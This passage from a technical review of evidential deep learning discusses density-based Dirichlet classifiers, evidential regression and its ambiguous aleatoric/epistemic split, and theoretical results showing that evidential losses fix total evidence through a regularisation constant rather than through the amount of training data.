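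For a test image, the method takes the logarithm of this density and rescales it to a number s between 0 and 1. The lowest log density of any training image becomes 0, the highest becomes 1, and anything outside this range moves to the nearer end. The prediction is

α_k = exp(s × logit_k)

Suppose one of ten logits is 5 and the others are 0. At s = 1, the largest Dirichlet parameter is 148 and vacuity is 0.06. At s = 0.5, the parameter is 12 and vacuity is 0.47, and at s = 0 the Dirichlet is flat. Multiplying the logits by s is the same as temperature scaling with a temperature of 1/s, except that the temperature is not fixed and grows without limit as s approaches 0.

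Yoon and Kim prove that the prediction tends to equal probabilities, and every α_k to 1, as the distance from the training data grows. The total concentration S does not always fall as the distance grows. With a leading logit of 1 and nine logits of −3, S is 3.2 at full density and 10 at zero density, so an unfamiliar image would seem to have more evidence than a familiar one. This can happen only when the original logits are low, and their results suggest that it is uncommon. The rescaling is also sensitive to outliers, because a single odd training image can set the zero point for s.

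With VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10, total concentration in Yoon and Kim's model detected house numbers with an AUPR of 0.86, compared with 0.79 for EDL and 0.78 for the Posterior Network. For detecting CIFAR-100 images, the AUPRs were 0.88, 0.84 and 0.82. Yoon and Kim took the other methods' house-number results from earlier papers. Their classifier was also more accurate than EDL's, at 91% against 84%, and its exponential outputs account for much of that difference.

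### Sample size, density and a separate classifier

Carlotti, Gligić and Farahi (2026), in *Density-Informed Pseudo-Counts for Calibrated Evidential Deep Learning*, first prove that under a standard EDL loss the ideal total evidence is the same for every input. They then replace this constant with a local count. If n training inputs have density p(x), a small neighbourhood of x contains about n × p(x) of them per unit of volume, and a fraction P(k | x) of these belong to class k. Their method, DIP-EDL, therefore sets

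α_k = 1 + n × p(x) × P(k | x)

By Bayes' rule, n × p(x) × P(k | x) equals N_k × p(x | k), so a Posterior Network would compute the same quantity as DIP-EDL if it worked on the inputs directly. DIP-EDL, however, estimates one overall density and a classifier instead of a density for each class. It trains the two separately, each with a loss that suits it. The classifier can even be a random forest, which has no gradients.

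With this construction, uncertainty shrinks as data accumulate. For ten classes and a density of 0.002, vacuity is 0.5 with 5,000 training inputs, 0.09 with 50,000 and 0.01 with 500,000. Carlotti and colleagues prove more generally that if the density estimate and the classifier both converge to the truth at an input, the Dirichlet concentrates on the true class probabilities there. The theorem covers the limit of infinite data, and they leave finite-sample guarantees to future work.

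The theorem assumes a density of inputs. The experiments follow the formula closely only for MNIST, where a normalising flow estimates the density of the pixels. For CIFAR-10, Carlotti and colleagues instead fitted Gaussians to the classifier's 640 features. They did the same with 32 features for spectra from LAMOST, a Chinese telescope. There, the classifier had to separate galaxies from quasars, and the OOD inputs were stars.

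| Training data | OOD data | DIP-EDL | Deep ensemble | Posterior Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Japanese characters | 1.000 | 0.983 | 0.960 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.966 | 0.963 | 0.776 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.900 | 0.907 | 0.769 |
| Galaxies and quasars | Stars | 0.679 | 0.743 | 0.532 |

By these AUROCs, Carlotti and colleagues' method, DIP-EDL, matches an ensemble on photographs with a single forward pass, but does worse than the ensemble on the spectra. Its large lead over the Posterior Network is harder to interpret, because that network classified only 82% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 95% for DIP-EDL and 96% for the ensemble.

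They also removed each factor from the formula in turn. The Brier score in the next table is the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and a target, so lower is better. The target is the correct label for CIFAR-10 and equal probabilities for SVHN.

| Version | Accuracy | AUROC on SVHN | Brier score, CIFAR-10 | Brier score, SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 95% | 0.969 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
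| Without the density | 95% | 0.501 | 0.08 | 0.64 |
| Without the classifier | 10% | 0.969 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| Without the sample size | 95% | 0.969 | 0.77 | 0.00 |

The classifier's class probabilities do not affect the detection of house numbers, because total concentration is 10 + n × p, which ranks inputs exactly as the density does. A detector that used only the Gaussians would have the same AUROC. The Dirichlet helps with the predictions by pulling the class probabilities towards equality where the density is low. Total evidence in the Posterior Network and the Natural Posterior Network is also a density multiplied by a constant, at least when all classes are the same size, so these methods can detect OOD data only as well as their densities can.

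### Densities in many dimensions

Estimating the density of raw images can fail badly. Charpentier and colleagues cite Glow, a large normalising flow that could not distinguish CIFAR-10 photographs from images of house numbers when it worked on pixels. Most density-based methods therefore use a learned space with fewer dimensions, although the number of dimensions still affects how well they work.

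If latent vectors follow a standard Gaussian in H dimensions, their average density is 1 / (4π)^(H/2). For 5,000 training images of one class, the average evidence is then as follows:

| Latent dimensions | Average density | Average evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.080 | 398 |
| 6 | 0.00050 | 2.5 |
| 16 | 0.0000000016 | 0.000008 |

In 16 dimensions, even the training images would have a vacuity of almost 1. Real classes form tighter clusters with higher densities, but the trend is the same. The Posterior Network did worse with 32 latent dimensions than with 6 or 10 on all four datasets in the original paper.

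The Natural Posterior Network compensates with a budget B that grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. The budget can affect accuracy as well as uncertainty. With four latent dimensions and one version of the flow, a budget of 1 gave 62% accuracy on MNIST, while a budget equal to the number of training images gave 99%. Charpentier and colleagues found the exponential budgets more stable overall and got good results in 16 dimensions. But an exponential budget does not depend on the size of the training set, so the evidence is no longer a count of training images.

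A pseudo-count also depends on the scale of the latent space. If an encoder halved every coordinate of a six-dimensional latent vector, all densities and the evidence would rise 64-fold. The Posterior Network limits such rescaling with batch normalisation, which fixes the spread of each coordinate. Without batch normalisation, a version that added the flows to an already trained encoder classified only 15% of the Sensorless Drive inputs correctly.

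Gaussians are easier to fit than flows, but fitting them is still hard in 640 dimensions. An unrestricted covariance matrix of that size has 205,120 different entries, while CIFAR-10 has only 5,000 training images per class. By the formula above, the average density would be about 10^−352, so n × p is practically zero unless the method rescales the density. DIP-EDL has a scale parameter for the density, and Carlotti and colleagues report that the method is robust to the parameter's value and to errors in the density estimate.

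Paplhám and colleagues' result on the best possible OOD score implies that ranking inputs by training density alone, even when the density is exact, is optimal only if OOD inputs are spread evenly over the space. Whether they are spread evenly depends on the choice of space, since inputs spread evenly over pixel values are not spread evenly over a classifier's features.

### Feature collapse

An encoder may also map an unfamiliar input to the same latent region as training data, a problem called feature collapse. The input then gets high evidence even if the density estimate is accurate. The certainty budget does not prevent this, because it limits the total evidence over the latent space, and any number of images can share one latent vector.

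Some collapse is unavoidable when an encoder reduces an image to a few numbers. A digit image has 784 pixels, so if the encoder is linear around it and outputs six numbers, the image can change in at least 778 independent directions without moving the latent vector. Classification depends on such insensitivity, because changes that don't affect the label shouldn't affect the output. The training loss does not preserve features that would reveal an unfamiliar image but don't help to tell the known classes apart. For example, Charpentier and colleagues note that a network trained to classify shapes would probably miss a change of colour. They regard this as a reasonable definition of OOD because colour is irrelevant to the task, though it is less reasonable if the new colour means that the camera has failed.

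The evidence for how often collapse occurs is indirect. Pearce and colleagues found that collapse explained more of softmax confidence's failures than runaway extrapolation did. In the Posterior Network experiments with VGG-16, the AUPR was 0.99 for house numbers with out-of-range pixel values but 0.78 for those with normal values. Either the encoder placed many of the images with normal values among the training data or the flows were inaccurate between the clusters, and the cause can't be determined from the score. Simpler images show less sign of a problem. In a plot of the Natural Posterior Network's latent space, Japanese characters are clearly separated from the MNIST digits.

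Adding latent dimensions leaves room for more features but makes the density harder to estimate. Yoon and Kim instead constrain the encoder with spectral normalisation, which limits how much it can stretch distances. This prevents small changes to an image from causing large changes in its features, but it does not by itself prevent feature collapse, where different images get nearly the same features. Preventing collapse also requires a limit on how much the encoder can shrink distances, which residual blocks can provide. A residual block outputs x + g(x), and if g multiplies distances by at most 0.5, the block cannot shrink any distance by more than half. The limit weakens with depth, since ten such blocks could still shrink a distance about a thousandfold.

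Yoon and Kim's guarantee about distances between input images requires an encoder made of residual blocks. VGG-16, which they used for CIFAR-10, has none, so the guarantee does not cover their main experiment. With the largest mean probability as the score, spectral normalisation still raised the AUPR on house numbers from 0.804 to 0.845 without the density. Adding only the density raised it to 0.850, and using both raised it to 0.855. Constraining the feature space with spectral normalisation therefore gave most of the improvement that the density gave.

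## Evidential regression

Many networks predict a number, such as the distance to each point in a photograph, instead of a class. A standard way to add uncertainty is to have the network output the mean and variance of a Gaussian. The variance represents aleatoric uncertainty, which is how widely the true values scatter for similar inputs. Like a softmax output, this Gaussian does not show whether the network had any basis for its prediction. To address this, *Deep Evidential Regression* (Amini, Schwarting and colleagues, 2019) applies the idea behind EDL to regression. The network outputs a distribution over the unknown mean and variance, just as EDL outputs a distribution over class probabilities.

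### The Normal-Inverse-Gamma model

The counterpart of the Dirichlet is the Normal-Inverse-Gamma distribution, which has four parameters, m, κ, a and b. In this model, a value y arises in three steps:

σ² comes from an inverse-gamma distribution with parameters a and b

μ comes from a Gaussian with mean m and variance σ²/κ

y comes from a Gaussian with mean μ and variance σ²

The network outputs all four parameters for each input, with κ and b positive and a greater than 1. They give the prediction and both kinds of uncertainty directly:

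prediction = m

aleatoric uncertainty = b / (a − 1)

epistemic uncertainty = b / (κ(a − 1))

The aleatoric term is the expected value of σ², and the epistemic term is the variance of μ. The aleatoric term divided by the epistemic term is κ, which works like a number of observations, because the average of κ measurements has a variance κ times smaller than that of a single measurement. If the aleatoric term is 4 and κ is 16, the epistemic term is 0.25.

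A training label reveals y but not μ or σ², so the loss averages over both. The result is a Student-t distribution, a bell curve with heavier tails than a Gaussian. It has its centre at m, 2a degrees of freedom and a squared width of

w² = b(1 + κ) / (κa)

The main part of the loss is the negative log-likelihood of the label under this distribution. Amini and colleagues add a penalty on evidence, which they measure as 2κ + a:

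λ × |y − m| × (2κ + a)

The penalty on evidence is zero when the prediction is exactly right and grows with the error. EDL's KL penalty cannot be used here because the KL divergence from a Normal-Inverse-Gamma distribution with zero evidence is undefined. Amini and colleagues tried a small positive amount of evidence instead of zero, but the results were extremely sensitive to that amount.

### Depth estimation

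Amini and colleagues trained an evidential network to estimate the depth of every pixel in photographs of indoor scenes, using over 27,000 images from the NYU Depth v2 dataset. They checked how often the true depth fell within the predicted confidence intervals. The calibration error is 0 if 90% intervals contain the true depth 90% of the time, and likewise at every other level. It was 0.033 for the evidential network, 0.048 for ensembles and 0.126 for dropout. An ensemble of five networks predicted depth about as accurately as the evidential network, with a root-mean-square error of 0.023 against 0.024, but it took 3.7 times as long and had five times as many parameters.

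Amini and colleagues then tested the same networks on out-of-distribution (OOD) data, using outdoor driving scenes from the ApolloScape dataset, and recorded the average predictive entropy of each image. The evidential network's entropy was clearly higher on the outdoor scenes, and they describe the separation as on par with that of the other methods. The test was easy because streets look very different from kitchens and bedrooms. In a reply to reviewers, they agreed that their method does not guarantee high epistemic uncertainty far from the training data.

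### What the likelihood leaves open

The network has four outputs, but the Student-t distribution has only three parameters (centre, width and degrees of freedom). *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Evidential Regression* (Meinert, Gawlikowski and Lavin, 2022) points out that the likelihood therefore cannot determine how the uncertainty divides into aleatoric and epistemic parts. The likelihood depends on κ and b only through b(1 + κ)/κ, so a change in one can cancel a change in the other. The following table shows four settings with a = 2 and the same m.

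| κ | b | Aleatoric | Epistemic | Evidence, 2κ + a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 1.98 | 2.02 |

In every row, b(1 + κ)/κ is 2, w² is 1 and the total variance is 2, so all four settings give any label the same likelihood. More training data therefore would not help to choose between the four settings, even though the epistemic share of the variance ranges from 20% to 99%.

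*Amplitude Uncertainties Everywhere All at Once* (2025), a particle physics study, and *Theoretical Study on the Evidential Learning-based Variational Autoencoder* (2026) later described the same redundancy.

### How the penalty affects κ

The penalty distinguishes between the rows, but it always favours a smaller κ. Unless the prediction is exactly right, the network can lower its loss by reducing κ towards zero and adjusting b to keep the likelihood constant. In the limit, all the predicted uncertainty is epistemic, whatever the data. The values a trained network outputs therefore depend on how far this process had gone when training stopped.

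Meinert and colleagues followed this process in 50 networks trained on 1,000 points from the curve y = x³, with x between −4 and 4 and noise of standard deviation 3. The penalty's gradient with respect to κ is 2λ|y − m|, so κ falls fastest where the errors are largest. This gradient shrinks as the fit improves, so the errors in the first few epochs largely determine κ's final value. The likelihood also slows the fall, since a smaller κ widens the Student-t distribution unless b falls too. Meinert and colleagues conclude that the speed of convergence at each point serves as a proxy for epistemic uncertainty.

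Epistemic uncertainty was high outside the training interval, as in the original paper. The choice of curve may have contributed to this result. An untrained network typically outputs values near zero, while x³ reaches 64 at x = 4, so errors early in training are largest at the ends of the interval. The network may have continued the downward trend in κ beyond the ends of the interval.

The aleatoric estimates were wrong even within the training interval. The true noise had a standard deviation of 3 everywhere, but the estimate peaked at about 0.7. The width w, which the likelihood does determine, was close to 3. Since a was about 2, these figures imply that κ was about 0.03 at the peak, so the network classed about 97% of the variance as epistemic, although most of it was noise.

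Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024), in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, tested the absolute size of the epistemic term on the same curve. They trained ordinary networks on 100 separately drawn datasets to measure how much the predictions varied with the data. They then compared this variation with the epistemic uncertainty of evidential networks that used an entropy penalty instead of the original penalty. The evidential networks predicted the mean well, but their epistemic uncertainty did not match the measured variation.

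### Why the ranking can still be useful

The epistemic term equals the total variance divided by 1 + κ. When κ is small for all inputs, the two are almost equal, so ranking inputs by epistemic uncertainty is nearly the same as ranking them by total predicted variance. The likelihood determines this total variance on the training data. Inputs that the network fits poorly can therefore rank high, but so will familiar inputs with noisy labels.

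Meinert and colleagues found this pattern when they reran the depth experiment with the original code. The epistemic score was almost identical to the width w. They had proposed w as a better measure of aleatoric uncertainty and 1/√κ as a better measure of epistemic uncertainty, but 1/√κ was less useful on this task.

Meinert and colleagues also trained a network with an ordinary Gaussian likelihood and no evidence penalty. Its predicted standard deviation also separated indoor from outdoor images, and the separation was better after 45,000 training steps than after 26,000, although calibration got worse. A plain Gaussian network is therefore the natural baseline for evidential regression, much as softmax confidence is for classification. They still consider the evidential method a useful heuristic, for example where a high score only sends a case to a human.

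### Changes to the penalty

Some later changes fix problems in training without addressing the split. Ye, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty Regularized Evidential Regression*, show that the network cannot learn properly from examples to which it assigns very high uncertainty. The cause is the same as in EDL's zero-evidence problem: a is 1 plus the softplus of a raw output, and the softplus is almost flat when a is close to 1. Their remedy is to add the term

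−|y − m| × ln(exp(a − 1) − 1)

The logarithm is the raw output itself, so the gradient no longer passes through the flat part of the softplus.

*Improving evidential deep learning via multi-task learning* (2021) instead adds a squared-error loss to improve the prediction m. It caps the gradient of this loss when the error exceeds a threshold that depends on κ and a.

Another proposal, which *A Comprehensive Survey on Evidential Deep Learning and Its Applications* describes, adds the penalty

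(y − m)² × κ(a − 1) / (b(1 + κ))

This penalty is the squared error divided by the total variance, so the network can reduce it by raising its uncertainty when it is wrong. But all four rows of the earlier table have a total variance of 2, so this penalty does not distinguish between them either.

Meinert and colleagues changed the penalty to stop label noise from affecting κ. The original penalty pushes κ down wherever errors are large, even if noise causes them, so they divided the error by the predicted width. They tested this on a flat line with one narrow spike, where the noise had ten times the standard deviation to the right of the spike as to the left. The network could not fit the spike, so epistemic uncertainty should have been high there and equal on both sides. With the original penalty, it was lopsided. A Gaussian version of the loss with the rescaled error made it symmetric,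 although the results varied between training runs.

A penalty can also select one particular split. *Uncertainty quantification in neural network-based glucose prediction for diabetes* (2026) replaces the evidence measure with the KL divergence from a reference distribution. The reference has the same m and κ as the network's output, but its a is 1 and its b is a value b_r that the designer chooses. For a fixed a, the divergence is smallest when b = a × b_r, so the designer's choice of b_r determines the split, rather than the data. In the earlier example with a = 2, setting b_r to 0.5 would favour the row with equal aleatoric and epistemic terms, and setting it to 0.2 would favour the row with 0.4 and 1.6.

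### Changes to the parameters

*ELECTRIC* (2026), a paper on computed tomography, describes an alternative in which the network predicts the size n, mean and sum of squares of an imaginary dataset. Bayes' rule then combines these with a fixed prior to give m, κ, a and b. In the standard form of this update, κ increases by n and a increases by n/2. The likelihood determines a, which then determines n and κ, so the redundancy disappears. However, the heaviness of the Student-t distribution's tails depends on a, so the epistemic share would depend on the shape of the errors, which need not reflect how much training data lies near the input.

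Wang (2026), in *PEEL*, argues that a penalty or prior can select a split but cannot supply the missing information, and that a separate measurement can. His method, also for CT, first trains a network with the likelihood alone, which determines m, a and the total variance V. It then freezes this network and simulates the scanner's noise repeatedly for the same object. The variance u of the resulting reconstructions serves as the aleatoric uncertainty, and a small additional network learns to predict it from a single scan. The other two parameters follow from

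b = (a − 1)u and κ = u / (V − u)

With a = 2 and V = 2, a measured u of 1 gives κ = 1, and a u of 0.4 gives κ = 0.25. On 30 new simulated objects at five radiation doses, the rank correlation between predicted and measured aleatoric variance was between 0.83 and 0.95. Wang tested only objects similar to the training data and had no true values for the epistemic part. The method also needs repeated noisy measurements of the same object, which a scanner simulation provides but most datasets do not.

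### A test on unfamiliar materials

In *Benchmarking GNNs for OOD Materials Property Prediction with Uncertainty Quantification*, Tan, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested evidential regression under distribution shift. They built 1,375 tasks from six materials datasets, mostly by holding out groups of materials with similar structures or unusual properties. They then used the evidential loss and a dropout layer to train 12 types of graph neural network, which represent a material as a graph of its atoms.

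The table shows the rank correlation between uncertainty and prediction error, averaged over the networks. A value of 1 means that uncertainty orders the errors perfectly, and 0 means that it is uninformative. The evidential score is the sum of the aleatoric and epistemic terms. The dropout score is the variance of the predictions over 50 passes, and the combined score averages the evidential parameters over those passes.

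| Predicted property | Evidential | Dropout | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refractive index | 0.61 | 0.36 | 0.43 |
| Shear modulus | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.25 |
| Formation energy | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| Band gap | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.32 |
| Exfoliation energy | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| Superconducting temperature | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.15 |

The evidential score did better than dropout on four of the six datasets and needed one pass instead of 50. But only one of its correlations was above 0.3, so it was usually a weak guide to which predictions were wrong. The ambiguous split can't explain the weak correlations, because the score uses the total variance. All three scores came from networks trained with the evidential loss, so the comparison does not show whether a plain Gaussian network or an ensemble would have done better.

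Tan and colleagues also report that their training reduced the average prediction error by 71% on three of the datasets. But most of the figures for standard training came from an earlier paper, and the new networks also used dropout, so the evidential loss may account for only part of the reduction.

The size of the uncertainty was even less reliable than its ranking. On the hardest refractive-index tasks, the 12 networks had similar average errors, between 1.51 and 1.67, but their average evidential uncertainty ranged from 0.9 to 330,000. Both uncertainty terms have *a* − 1 in the denominator, so values of *a* very close to 1 probably produced the largest uncertainties.

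## What the training objectives determine

The loss for evidential regression cannot determine how uncertainty divides into aleatoric and epistemic parts. A similar question arises for classifiers that output a Dirichlet distribution, which has a mean and a total concentration S, because they are trained only on labels. Labels can be used to check the mean, but since 2022 several groups of theorists have mostly concluded that they cannot determine S. Under the usual objectives, S on training inputs depends on a constant that the designer chooses.

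### A loss that is lowest at full certainty

*Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2022) begins with the point that a learner needs labels drawn from the class probabilities to estimate them, and would need probability vectors drawn from a Dirichlet to estimate it in the same way. No such sample of vectors can exist, because each input has a single true vector of class probabilities. A second-order distribution, such as a Dirichlet, describes a belief about that vector, and the data contain no correct belief to compare it with.

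Most evidential losses average an ordinary loss, such as cross-entropy or squared error, over probability vectors p drawn from a Dirichlet distribution. Both losses are convex in p, so by Jensen's inequality the loss at the mean vector is never larger than the average loss. Collapsing the Dirichlet to a single point at its mean therefore never raises the loss and usually lowers it.

Suppose a coin has landed heads three times in four tosses. The table gives the average cross-entropy over those tosses for two-class Dirichlets with a mean of 0.75 for heads.

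| Parameters | S | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 4 | 0.708 |
| (30, 10) | 40 | 0.575 |
| (300, 100) | 400 | 0.564 |
| All probability at 0.75 | unlimited | 0.562 |

The loss keeps falling as the distribution narrows. Because it is an average that depends only on the proportion of heads, it takes the same values for three heads in four tosses as for 750 in 1,000. Minimising it therefore leads to complete certainty about the coin after four tosses, just as after 1,000.

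Most evidential losses include a penalty on narrow distributions, which prevents the collapse. Bengs and colleagues (2022) set two conditions for a faithful second-order distribution. Its uncertainty should shrink steadily as the training set grows, and it should narrow to a single point with unlimited data. They argued that a loss with no penalty, or too weak a one, breaks the first condition, and that too strong a penalty breaks the second.

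Shen and colleagues found that the proofs of the two claims about penalties wrongly treat the differential entropy of a single point as 0. The correct value is minus infinity, because differential entropy falls without limit as a distribution narrows. Any positive weight on an entropy penalty therefore makes the loss infinite at complete collapse. The claim about weak penalties is false, but the claim about strong penalties still holds, and Shen and colleagues prove it for every positive weight. The error does not affect the result for losses without a penalty.

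### Why labels cannot reward an honest report

A loss is a proper scoring rule if forecasters minimize their expected loss by reporting the probabilities they believe. Cross-entropy has this property. A forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 0.7 expects a loss of 0.61 from reporting 0.7 and 0.76 from reporting 0.9. Ordinary classifiers trained with cross-entropy can therefore learn class probabilities from labels alone.

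Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023), in *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, looked for a loss with the same property one level up. Suppose a forecaster's belief is the second-order distribution Q, and they report a second-order distribution R. If L(R, y) is the loss when the label turns out to be y, their expected loss is

the average, over p drawn from Q and then y drawn from p, of L(R, y)

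The loss depends on the label and not directly on p. Under the belief Q, label k has probability m_k, the mean of p_k, so the expected loss simplifies to

m_1 L(R, 1) + … + m_K L(R, K)

The expected loss depends on Q only through its mean. Suppose one person knows nothing about a coin and holds a Dirichlet belief with parameters (1, 1), while another has tossed it many times and holds one with parameters (50, 50). These beliefs have the same mean, so every report has the same expected loss for both people, and any report that is best for one is also best for the other. No loss L can therefore make reporting their own belief the uniquely best choice for each person. Bengs and colleagues reach this conclusion for regression as well as classification.

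Shen and colleagues consider the result limited because it covers only losses that compare a report with a label. If a designer first constructs a suitable target distribution, for instance from networks trained on different samples of the data, another network can learn to match it by minimising a divergence. That objection holds for methods that construct such a target, but it does not apply to the standard evidential losses, whose target depends only on the label.

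### One divergence behind most objectives

The penalised losses do have a definite optimum, and Shen and colleagues worked out what it is. Take the expected cross-entropy with a KL penalty on the whole Dirichlet f, including the correct class y:

average of −ln p_y under f + λ × KL( f ‖ Dir(1, …, 1) )

Now define the target strength ν = 1/λ, and consider the Dirichlet that has ν units of evidence for class y and none for the others. The logarithm of its density is ν ln p_y plus a constant. Substituting this into the definition of the KL divergence shows that the loss equals

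λ × KL( f ‖ Dir(1, …, 1 + ν, …, 1) ) + a constant

This is the training-data term of a reverse-KL Prior Network. The Posterior Network and the Natural Posterior Network use an entropy bonus instead of the KL penalty, but the two are equivalent because the KL divergence from a flat density is the negative differential entropy plus a constant. Belief matching, derived from variational inference in 2020, also uses this loss. Researchers thus reached the same objective from several starting points, and the methods differ only in the prior, the use of OOD data and how the network computes α.

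An input may occur with different labels. If η_k is the true probability of class k for that input, averaging the loss over the labels replaces ν ln p_y with ν(η_1 ln p_1 + … + η_K ln p_K). The optimum is then the Dirichlet with parameters

α_k = 1 + ν η_k

For a general prior, the prior's parameters replace the 1s. The formula contains the true class probabilities and the constant ν, but not the size of the training set or the density of training data near the input.

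With ten classes, a flat prior and λ = 0.01, ν is 100. An input that always belongs to class 1 has the optimal parameters (101, 1, …, 1), and one that belongs equally often to classes 1 and 2 has (51, 51, 1, …, 1). In both cases S is 110 and vacuity is 10/110 = 0.09. The optimum does not depend on the number of training images, so even in the limit of infinite data, where an ideal network would learn the class probabilities exactly, its vacuity would still be 0.09.

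Changing λ changes every measure of uncertainty. The next table gives the optimum for an input that always belongs to class 1 and therefore has zero true aleatoric uncertainty. The aleatoric estimate is the expected entropy, which is at most 2.30 for ten classes.

| λ | S | Vacuity | Largest mean probability | Aleatoric estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 1.49 |
| 0.01 | 110 | 0.09 | 0.92 | 0.43 |
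| 0.001 | 1,010 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.07 |

Shen and colleagues therefore call both kinds of uncertainty spurious. Epistemic uncertainty stays constant as data accumulate, when it should vanish, and aleatoric uncertainty varies with a training setting even though it should be a property of the data.

The formula does not cover some methods. A Prior Network trained with forward KL learns a mixture of the targets, which Malinin and Gales found has bad effects on ambiguous images. The squared-error loss of Sensoy and colleagues fits the general scheme if a Gaussian likelihood replaces the categorical one, but its optimum has no closed form. I-EDL, which uses Fisher information weights, does not fit the scheme.

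Shen and colleagues analyse a version of the EDL loss that penalises evidence for every class, whereas the original loss of Sensoy and colleagues does not penalise evidence for the correct class. If an input always has the same label, the original loss does not limit its evidence, and the optimal vacuity is 0 instead of a fixed positive number. Where labels conflict, the penalty acts on each class in turn and limits the evidence. This is consistent with Davies and colleagues' observation that EDL's total concentration, S, follows the error rate almost exactly. The theorem's constant does not apply to the original loss, but S still reflects label conflict, and a larger sample would not change it.

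### Tests on sample size and regularisation weight

The optimum assumes a perfectly flexible network and unlimited data, so a trained network may not match it. Shen and colleagues tested four methods with the reverse-KL objective: the Prior Network, belief matching, the Posterior Network and the Natural Posterior Network. All four behaved as the optimum predicts. As the training set grew, test accuracy rose, but the average mutual information on held-out images stayed almost constant and never approached zero. The estimate of aleatoric uncertainty changed with λ. They found the same behaviour on simulated two-dimensional data.

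The argument also applies to the Posterior Network, even though its evidence formula includes the number of training images. Its encoder trains on the same loss and can tighten or spread out the latent clusters until the evidence approaches the target, so the evidence after training need not reflect the number of training images. The network's default weight of 0.00001 corresponds to a target of 100,000 units of evidence for every training image.

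A second test varied λ from 0.0001 to 0.1 for networks trained on CIFAR-10 and measured the average AUROC over four OOD datasets. Smaller values, which require enormous evidence on the training images regardless of the size of the training set, generally gave better detection. For vacuity to express a justified degree of doubt, λ would instead have to be chosen to match the amount of data.

### A separate probability vector for each example

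Carlotti and colleagues explain the missing sample size by identifying the statistical model that evidential training fits. In this model, each training example i has its own unknown vector of class probabilities p_i, drawn from the prior, and a single label drawn from p_i. The posterior for p_i is therefore based on one observation, however many other examples there are.

Under a flat Dirichlet prior, Bayes' rule would add 1 to the parameter of the observed class. Carlotti and colleagues raise the likelihood to the power ν, which counts the label ν times, so the posterior becomes Dir(1, …, 1 + ν, …, 1). They use amortised variational inference, in which a neural network computes an approximate posterior for each example from its input. They prove that fitting this network is exactly equivalent to training on the expected cross-entropy with a KL penalty of weight 1/ν.

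The coin shows how much depends on whether the examples share a probability. In the ordinary model, all tosses have the same unknown chance of heads, and each toss adds to the evidence about it. In the evidential model, each toss has its own chance of heads. Since a coin has no distinguishing inputs, the network must give one answer for all the tosses, and the best compromise averages their separate posteriors' parameters. With a flat prior and λ = 0.01, the results are as follows:

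| Tosses | Heads | Ordinary Bayesian posterior | Evidential optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | (4, 2) | (76, 26) |
| 100 | 75 | (76, 26) | (76, 26) |
| 1,000 | 750 | (751, 251) | (76, 26) |

The two answers agree only when the number of tosses equals ν, so the target strength acts as an assumed sample size. The evidential answer is far too confident after four tosses and too cautious after a thousand.

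Both models' training objectives also include a KL penalty. The ordinary model applies it once to the whole dataset, so its relative weight shrinks as the dataset grows, whereas the evidential loss applies it once per example, so the penalty grows with the dataset and keeps the same relative weight.

In a real image dataset, hardly any input occurs twice, so a flexible enough network could also fit every label perfectly. It would then output ν units of evidence for each image's recorded label, giving every image the same vacuity, K / (K + ν). Sharing evidence between examples requires a measure of which inputs are close together. The evidential loss has none, and DIP-EDL adds one by replacing ν with a local count of training inputs.

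### Comparison with resampled training sets

The results so far concern how S should vary with the amount of data. Jürgens and colleagues ask whether the learned distribution has the right width at a given sample size. As in their regression test, they compare it with a reference distribution, the spread of predictions from ordinary networks trained on separately drawn datasets of that size.

Their simulated classification task had one input, x, and two classes. The probability of the positive class was 0.5 + 0.4 sin(2πx), and the training inputs lay between 0 and 0.5. For each training set size (100, 500 and 1,000 points), they trained 100 ordinary networks on separate samples and compared their predictions with those of evidential networks with nearly the same architecture.

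The two kinds of loss tested fail for different reasons. The first, which most evidential classifiers use, averages the loss over probability vectors drawn from the Dirichlet. Without a penalty, it produced distributions concentrated almost at a single point, and their parameters were still growing after 15,000 epochs, consistent with the coin example. An entropy penalty with λ = 0.01 widened the distributions, but they still differed substantially from the reference, especially at inputs beyond 0.5, where there were no training data.

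The second kind of objective averages the probabilities and then applies the loss to the mean. EDL's log loss and ordinary softmax training both have this form. Because such a loss doesn't determine S, 40 runs on the same training set ended with widely varying parameters. A penalty reduced the variation by selecting one of the equally good solutions.

Jürgens and colleagues describe the penalty as an "uncertainty budget". Minimising a loss with a penalty of weight λ is equivalent to minimising the loss while holding the total uncertainty on the training inputs at a level set by λ. They tried six values of λ from 0 to 0.5, and the distance from the reference stayed relatively high for all of them. Their theorem is weaker than this experiment because it establishes only that, for any source of data, some values of λ give the wrong distribution at some inputs. It leaves open whether a well-chosen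 λ could come close.

Under the formula of Shen and colleagues, the evidential optimum is unlikely to match the reference in general. The reference narrows as the training set grows and is usually wider where data are sparse, whereas the evidential optimum has the same S at every input and sample size. A single λ could therefore match the reference only if the amount of relevant data were the same everywhere.

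The reference depends on the architecture, loss and optimiser of the ordinary networks, and Jürgens and colleagues do not treat it as the true epistemic uncertainty. It also misses errors that all the networks share. If a model is too simple for the task, every resampled training set may lead to the same wrong prediction, and the reference will be narrow. A mismatch with the reference is strong evidence against interpreting the width as sampling uncertainty, but other interpretations may still hold.

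### Evidential scores as heuristics

Meinert and colleagues, who analysed the regression case, accept the mathematical objections but still consider evidential uncertainty a useful heuristic. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (Ramirez Milian and Oosterhuis, 2026) relies on this defence for its model of clicks on search results. The model separates the relevance of a result from the effect of its position on the page, and it outputs a two-class Dirichlet distribution for each.

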